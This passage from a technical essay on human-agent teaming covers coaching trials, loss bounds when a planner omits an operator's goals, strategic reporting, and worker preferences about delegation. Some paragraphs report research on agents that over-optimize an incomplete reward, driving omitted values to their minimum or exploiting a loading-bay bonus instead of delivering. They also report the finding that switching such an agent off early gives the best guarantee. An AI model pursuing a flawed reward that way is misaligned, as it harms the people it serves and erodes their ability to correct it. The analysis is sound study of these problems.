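| Average score without coaching | 78.6 | 5.3 |
| Average number of interventions | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Average rating of the coach (1 to 5) | 3.81 | 3.28 |

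Both differences in score were significant, and the Movers score already includes a deduction of 1 for each interruption. Scores in Movers also varied much less with coaching (standard deviation 8.4) than without it (21.7), which suggests that the coach mainly prevented badly coordinated games. One participant complained that a suggestion had come too late and wasted a few moves.

The trial is good evidence that a few well-timed suggestions can improve coordination, even with a rough model of the person. It gives less information about adherence, because Seo and colleagues set the probability that a person accepts a recommendation to 0.9 in advance, and participants reported how far they had followed the coach only in a survey. The robot teammate also had a programmed way of choosing its destinations, so the trial doesn't show how two people would respond to the same advice.

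The scores also don't measure how close the teams came to an optimal plan. The coach recommends the combination of destinations that is best according to its learned model, but that combination isn't necessarily part of an optimal joint policy. Because the coach observes the whole scene, its advice also gives the team information that neither member has. A coached team could therefore score higher than the best joint policy for the same team without a coach, even if its members sometimes ignored the advice.

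## When the operator has a goal the model omits

In most of the experiments with human partners, a joint score gave both players the same aim. An operator at work may also want to practise a skill, keep the tasks she enjoys or avoid blame for someone else's mistake. The agent can try to infer such a hidden goal if the model lists it as a possibility, as it eventually did with Tambe's unwillingness to give a talk. If the model omits the goal, nothing the operator does will lead the agent to consider it.

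A proof about the model's reward still holds when the model omits one of the operator's goals, but she judges the plan by a reward that includes that goal. How much worse the plan can be by her standard depends on how much the omitted goal matters and on whether she still follows the plan.

### If everyone follows the plan

Let $R$ be the reward in the model and $G$ the omitted value at each step, which lies between $-g$ and $g$. The true reward is $R+G$. Let $\pi$ be the plan that is optimal for $R$, and $\pi'$ the plan that is optimal for the true reward. Over $h$ steps, the omitted goal changes the value of any plan by at most $hg$, so

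$$V^{\text{true}}_{\pi} \;\ge\; V_{\pi} - hg \;\ge\; V_{\pi'} - hg \;\ge\; V^{\text{true}}_{\pi'} - 2hg.$$

The middle inequality holds because no plan has a higher reward under the model than $\pi$. The chosen plan is therefore within $2hg$ of the true optimum. The factor of 2 is necessary because the model's reward may be too high by $hg$ for the chosen plan and too low by the same amount for the better one. If the planner finds only a near-optimal plan, that plan's shortfall from the model's optimum adds to this bound.

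On a 20-step mission with step rewards between 0 and 1, an omitted goal with $g = 0.05$ can lower the value by at most 2 points out of 20. With $g = 0.5$, the bound is 20 points, the full range of the value, so it provides no guarantee.

On the easy-or-hard task with free messages, the handover plan scores 0.905 and leaving everything to the operator scores 0.80. Suppose the operator also values each easy task she does herself at $v$. Seven tasks in ten are easy, so doing everything is worth $0.80 + 0.7v$ to her, while the handover plan is still worth 0.905. Doing everything is better for her once $v$ exceeds 0.15. At $v = 0.3$, it is worth 1.01, which is 0.105 more than the handover plan.

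The general bound allows almost three times as much. Here the omitted value is either 0 or 0.3. Subtracting 0.15 from every step doesn't change which plan is best, so $g$ is 0.15 and the bound is 0.3.

This loss would not appear in the team's records. The team still scores 0.905 per task, as the planner predicted. The operator has good reason to follow the plan if she also cares about the score, because stepping in on an easy task that the agent is already doing lowers the team's expected score by 1.05 and gives her only 0.3.

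### If the operator departs from the plan

An operator who cares less about the score may step in anyway. If she does so on a fraction $q$ of the agent's easy tasks, the team's score falls to $0.905 - 0.735q$, which is below the simple plan's 0.80 when $q$ exceeds 1/7.

At $q = 0.2$, the team scores 0.758. Adding the 0.3 the operator gets from each easy task she attempts brings the total to 0.80. If the plan had given her everything, the team would have scored 0.80 and the total would have been 1.01. A manager who cares only about the team's score should therefore also let this operator have the easy tasks.

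For a general bound, suppose that the operator departs from the plan with probability at most $e$ at each step, and that the best and worst step rewards differ by $W$:

1. By step $t$, the chance that she has departed at least once is at most $te$.
2. Until she departs, the team behaves exactly as planned and loses nothing.
3. After she departs, the team can lose at most $W$ at each step, so the expected loss at step $t$ is at most $teW$.
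4. The total over $h$ steps is at most

$$eW(1 + 2 + \dots + h) = \frac{eWh(h+1)}{2}.$$

The bound grows with the square of the horizon because an early departure can reduce the score on every later step. With $e = 0.05$ and $W = 1$, it allows a loss of 2.75 points over 10 steps and 10.5 over 20. At 39 steps it reaches 39 points, the most the team could lose. If each step is a separate task, a departure harms only that task, and the bound shrinks to $eWh$. This smaller bound can be close to the actual loss. On the easy-or-hard task, scores range from −0.1 to 1 and the operator departs on $0.7q$ of the tasks, so the bound is $0.77q$, while the actual loss is $0.735q$.

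Departures also weaken a guarantee of a minimum probability of success. The plan may fail whenever the operator departs, so if the chance of departure is at most $e$ at each of $h$ steps, the guaranteed probability falls by up to $he$. For example, if a rescue team is guaranteed at least a 0.91 probability of success and the operator has at most a 1% chance of departing at each of ten steps, the guarantee drops to 0.81.

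If an operator both has an omitted goal and departs from the plan, the two losses add up. The true step rewards can differ by up to $W + 2g$, so the total loss is at most

$$2hg + \frac{e(W+2g)h(h+1)}{2}.$$

### Why the loss may have no useful bound

These formulas require a value for $g$, which is hard to supply for a goal nobody has thought of. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that in some settings no finite value of $g$ would be large enough.

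In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The agent's reward includes only some of these attributes, and the agent keeps changing the world to increase that reward until it reaches, or gets arbitrarily close to, the highest reward possible. If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the agent could still lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the reward includes.

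That may be harmless if the lowest level isn't very low. The main theorem gives the conditions under which the person ends up below any level of value one cares to name, whatever algorithm the agent uses:

- For any given level of value, the states that are both possible and worth at least that much form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or very bad.
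- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The first condition is necessary as well as sufficient. If it fails, an agent can maximize some incomplete reward while regularly returning to states the person finds acceptable.

For example, suppose an operator has ten hours to divide between the team's tasks and her own training, and the value of each is the natural logarithm of the hours spent on it. The model counts only the tasks:

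| Hours on tasks | Hours of training | Model's reward | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.69 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.08 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 2.30 | −2.30 |

A planner that maximizes the model's reward helps the operator for the first five hours of tasks but harms her beyond that. The tenth hour of tasks adds only 0.11 to the model's reward, while the value of her training falls without limit. A rule that reserves one hour for training would keep the total of reward and training value from falling below 2.20.

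This is consistent with the $2hg$ bound, because the logarithm has no lowest value and so no finite $g$ bounds it. A Dec-POMDP with finitely many states always has some finite $g$, though it may be too large to be useful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that the agent never stops optimizing. A planner with a short horizon and few possible actions may stop while its plan is still helping.

A small error in the reward can also produce a policy that fails to achieve the goal, according to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), which studies rewards that give some credit for reaching an intermediate stage. Suppose a delivery is worth 100 and takes 1,000 time steps, so a robot that keeps delivering earns an average of 0.1 per time step. If the model also gives the robot 1 for every time step it spends at the loading bay, the best policy is to stay there for ever. The error is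 only 1% of the reward for a delivery, but the robot makes no deliveries.

### Why full reporting breaks down

The proof that full reporting is optimal when messages are free assumes that the operator and the agent share a goal. An operator with a different goal may gain by misleading the agent. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) study a sender who has private information and a receiver who acts on the sender's report. They find that, in equilibrium, the report reveals only which of several ranges the true value lies in.

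*Module 4* (Jiang, 2025), a set of lecture slides, works through the simplest case. Applied to an operator and an agent, it might involve a job that needs between 0 and 60 minutes, with every length equally likely and the actual length known only to the operator. The agent wants to allot exactly the time needed, while the operator wants three minutes more (1/20 of the range). Each one's loss is the squared difference between the time allotted and the time they want.

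Suppose she reports truthfully and the agent believes her. She can then get her three extra minutes by adding three to every report. If the agent learns to subtract three, she'll add six, so exact reports can't remain truthful. Broad ranges can, because overstating the time would bring her far more than she wants:

| Time needed (minutes) | Time allotted (minutes) |
|---|---|
| under 8 | 4 |
| 8 to 28 | 18 |
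| over 28 | 44 |

For a job of exactly 8 minutes, she would like 11. The reports 4 and 18 are both 7 minutes from 11, so she is indifferent between them. She prefers 4 for a slightly shorter job and 18 for a slightly longer one. The same reasoning applies at 28 minutes.

Three is the largest number of distinguishable messages that can be stable here. In general, let $b$ be the bias as a share of the range, and let $a_i$ be the boundaries between messages. The agent allots the midpoint of each range, so the operator is indifferent at a boundary only if

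$$a_{i+1} = 2a_i - a_{i-1} + 4b.$$

Each range is therefore longer than the one before it by $4b$. For $n$ ranges to fit, $2n(n-1)b$ must be less than 1. With $b = 1/20$, this expression is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so at most three fit. When the bias is at least a quarter of the full range, or 15 minutes here, no informative report is stable.

With three messages, the typical (root-mean-square) error in the time allotted is 7.6 minutes, compared with 17.3 if the operator says nothing. Both would do better if she told the full truth, since the agent would make no error and she would always get just three minutes less than she wants. But she can't commit to telling the truth. The model also has stable outcomes with two messages and with one, which conveys nothing, so the operator and agent need a way to settle on the three-message outcome, which is the best of these.

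The agent could instead let the operator set the time. She would always take 3 minutes too many, so the error would be 3 minutes instead of 7.6. By the same formulas, delegating the decision is better for the agent than the best stable reporting as long as her bias is below 17.3 minutes. Delegation can therefore be sensible when their goals differ slightly, but the planner has to know that the difference is small.

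Sobel and Crawford's model assumes that lying carries no penalty and that the agent knows the operator's bias. Many people report honestly even without a penalty, and a system that logs how long jobs take can check their reports. An unreliable channel can never raise the best achievable score when the operator and agent share a reward, but *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) proves that it can when their goals differ. In the case Jiang works through, a small chance of error can leave both sides better off for almost every size of bias. *Noisy talk* also cites research in which mediators, extra rounds of talk or penalties for lying help. These remedies are for known differences in goals, and an agent whose model omits the operator's goal has no reason to use them.

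### Models that give each member its own reward

A partially observable stochastic game has the same parts as a Dec-POMDP, except that each member has its own reward $R_i(s,\mathbf{a})$. Jiang and Odom (2018), in *Toward Initiative Decision-Making for Distributed Human-Robot Teams*, describe the choice of when a robot should take over from a person as such a game. Like Seo and colleagues, they doubt that people would follow a Dec-POMDP policy faithfully.

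With separate rewards, no single number ranks the plans. The usual solution is an equilibrium, a set of policies from which no member can gain by changing alone. The easy-or-hard task shows what this gives up. Let the agent care only about the team's score, while the operator cares about the score and also values easy tasks at 0.3:

| Plan | Value to agent | Value to operator |
|---|---|---|
| Handover | 0.905 | 0.905 |
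| Operator does everything | 0.80 | 1.01 |

The handover plan and the plan in which the operator does everything are both equilibria. Under the handover plan, the operator loses more from a collision than she gains from an easy task. If she does everything, the agent can only interfere. The agent does better under one plan and the operator under the other, and the equilibrium condition alone can't be used to choose between them.

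Finding the best equilibrium is at least as hard as solving a Dec-POMDP, because when the operator and the agents have the same rewards, the best equilibrium is the optimal joint policy.

An interactive POMDP (I-POMDP) avoids choosing an equilibrium by planning for only one member of the team. Its states combine the physical situation with a model of the other member, which can include that person's preferences, capabilities and beliefs. The robot then chooses its best response to what it expects the operator to do. This takes a great deal of computation, partly because the operator's beliefs include beliefs about the robot, which include the robot's beliefs about the operator, and so on. Jiang and Odom avoid this nesting because their operator works at a distance and sends every command through the robot, so the robot can use those commands in place of a model of her beliefs. But an I-POMDP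 still relies on a list of possible models of the operator, and it omits any goal that none of them includes.

*Who Should Do What?* (2025) takes another approach, making the operator's effort part of the equilibrium. A coordinator assigns each task to an AI, a person, or an AI whose work a person reviews. The person dislikes effort and adjusts it to the AI's accuracy. The solution is a generalized Nash equilibrium, in which one side's choices can limit the other's options. The paper identifies when adaptive delegation is guaranteed to lead to effective cooperation, which is a weaker guarantee than optimality.

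An operator who wants to save effort may stop checking an agent's results when the agent improves, so that more errors get through. Suppose she values the effort of checking a result at 0.05 and catching an error at 1, and checking catches every error. If the agent is wrong 10% of the time, checking a result is worth 0.10 to her on average, so she checks them all and no errors get through. If the agent improves and is wrong only 4% of the time, checking is worth only 0.04, so she stops and every error gets through. A planner that had measured how often she checked the old agent's results would still predict that none do. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) cites evidence that people reduce their effort when an AI's predictions are confident.

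In a model of a firm and a worker, *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) finds that the firm wants at least as much human effort per project as the worker chooses to give. The firm pays for running the AI, so it may still want human effort after the worker would prefer to stop. This difference in interests persists even when both judge the AI's abilities correctly.

### Tasks people want to keep

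An operator who wants to keep easy tasks is not unusual. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations on 844 tasks they do on a computer. Workers rated how much they would want an AI system to do each task for them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely), after considering how much they enjoyed the task and whether they feared for their jobs.

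The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of the tasks. Workers most often wanted automation to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks had a rating above 3, and one worker there wanted help with tedious steps but "No content creation". Workers were less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed (correlation −0.28) or that made them worry about losing their jobs (−0.22). These correlations are modest, so a planner couldn't predict from enjoyment alone what a particular person wants to keep.

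Shao and colleagues also asked 52 AI experts how much human involvement each task needed. Workers wanted more involvement than the experts considered necessary for 47.5% of the tasks, and the two groups agreed on only 26.9%. How much workers wanted a task automated correlated only weakly (0.17) with how well the experts thought AI could do it. Allocating tasks by capability alone would therefore often conflict with what workers want.

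Some of this disagreement is about the agent's reliability rather than about goals. In interviews, 28% of participants expressed fears or other negative feelings about using AI, and 45% of those mainly doubted that it was accurate or reliable. A Dec-POMDP can represent such doubts as different estimates of the agent's success rate, and evidence may settle them. In the same group, 23% feared that AI would replace them. Better evidence of the agent's accuracy would not remove that fear and might increase it.

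The survey doesn't give a value for $g$ or $v$, because nobody can convert a rating out of 5 into points of team reward. It also doesn't show how often people would take back tasks assigned to an agent. Shao and colleagues add that some workers may have hidden their real views because they worried about surveillance or their jobs.

### Authority and responsibility

Workers may also care about what comes with a task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that delegation transfers authority, responsibility and accountability as well as work. It covers both people delegating to AI and AI delegating to people. In ride-hailing and logistics, software already assigns tasks to workers and measures their performance, and research links this to stress and worse jobs. The paper concludes that delegation from AI to people currently doesn't take human welfare into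 account.

A Dec-POMDP doesn't represent who is to blame for a failure. Under the handover plan, 6.5% of tasks fail. The agent causes just over half of these failures, on easy tasks that the operator never sees. If her employer holds her accountable for the team's results, she is still fully responsible for them even though the plan has removed most of her work. She might reasonably start checking the agent's tasks, which would count as a departure from the plan in the model.

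Experts disagree about who should have final authority. Jiang and Odom contrast a principle of human-centred automation, which gives it to the operator, with an argument that automation must have it when time is critical. A planner can compare the expected scores of the two arrangements, but it can't determine who should be accountable for the result.

Maintaining the operator's skills is a goal that is easier to add to a model. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind suggests AI should occasionally assign humans busywork*, Tomašev and colleagues also propose giving people some tasks that the AI could do, so that they keep their skills. On the easy-or-hard task, each easy task is worth 0.8 if the operator attempts it and 0.95 if the agent does. If the agent sends her one easy task in ten for practice, the team loses about 0.01 per task. The practice is worthwhile if it keeps her success rate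 on hard tasks at least 3.5 percentage points higher than it would be without it.

### Can designers add the goal once they know it?

Defenders of the shared-reward model can reply that an omitted goal only means the reward function is unfinished, and that designers can add the goal once they learn of it and plan again. This often works. In the Electric Elves, a penalty for repeated delays stopped an agent from moving the same meeting almost 50 times. On the easy-or-hard task, adding 0.3 for each easy task the operator does makes the planner choose the plan that gives her every task. This addition also removes the need to choose between two equilibria, because the operator and the agent share a reward again.

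Designers first have to notice that the model omits one of the operator's goals. If she follows the plan, the score doesn't reflect what she loses. If she departs from it to pursue that goal, the planner may misclassify the departure as carelessness, poor skill or low compliance, and assign her even less to do.

Next, they need to know how much the goal matters to the operator, and she may not report this accurately. Suppose the planner will give her every task if she reports a value above 0.15. An operator who cares about the team's score as much as the planner does has no reason to exaggerate. One who gives the score half as much weight prefers to do every task once her true value exceeds 0.075. If her true value is 0.1, she gains by reporting 0.2, and the team's score plus her true value falls from 0.905 to 0.87. The harm here is small, but the reply assumes that people report their goals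 accurately, and people whose goals differ from the team's may have reason not to.

The correction must also come in time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a person who can change the agent's reward at regular intervals or switch the agent off. Without further assumptions, switching it off immediately gives the best guarantee, because the agent might destroy much of something valuable for a tiny gain in reward. They prove an improvement if the agent never wastes resources, the reward always lists the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use, and the agent changes the world slowly enough for the person to react.

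In the ten-hour example, suppose the operator starts with two hours of tasks and eight of training. The reward should count tasks until she reaches five hours of tasks, and planning should then stop or change. If nobody updates the reward until she spends more than eight hours on tasks, she is worse off than before planning began.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider an agent that leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain in the agent's reward is then also a gain for the person, and combining this restriction with regular updates leads to the best possible outcome. But they admit that it is difficult to keep an agent from affecting a large and unknown set of things.

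Even a goal that everyone knows about needs a weight. If the operator's enjoyment of easy tasks counts in full at 0.3, she gets all the tasks, and the team's score falls by 0.105 per task. At half weight, her enjoyment counts as 0.15, and giving her all the tasks ties with leaving the easy ones to the agent. At any lower weight, the agent keeps the easy tasks. The designer can't determine the right weight by watching the team work, and the operator and her employer may well disagree about it.
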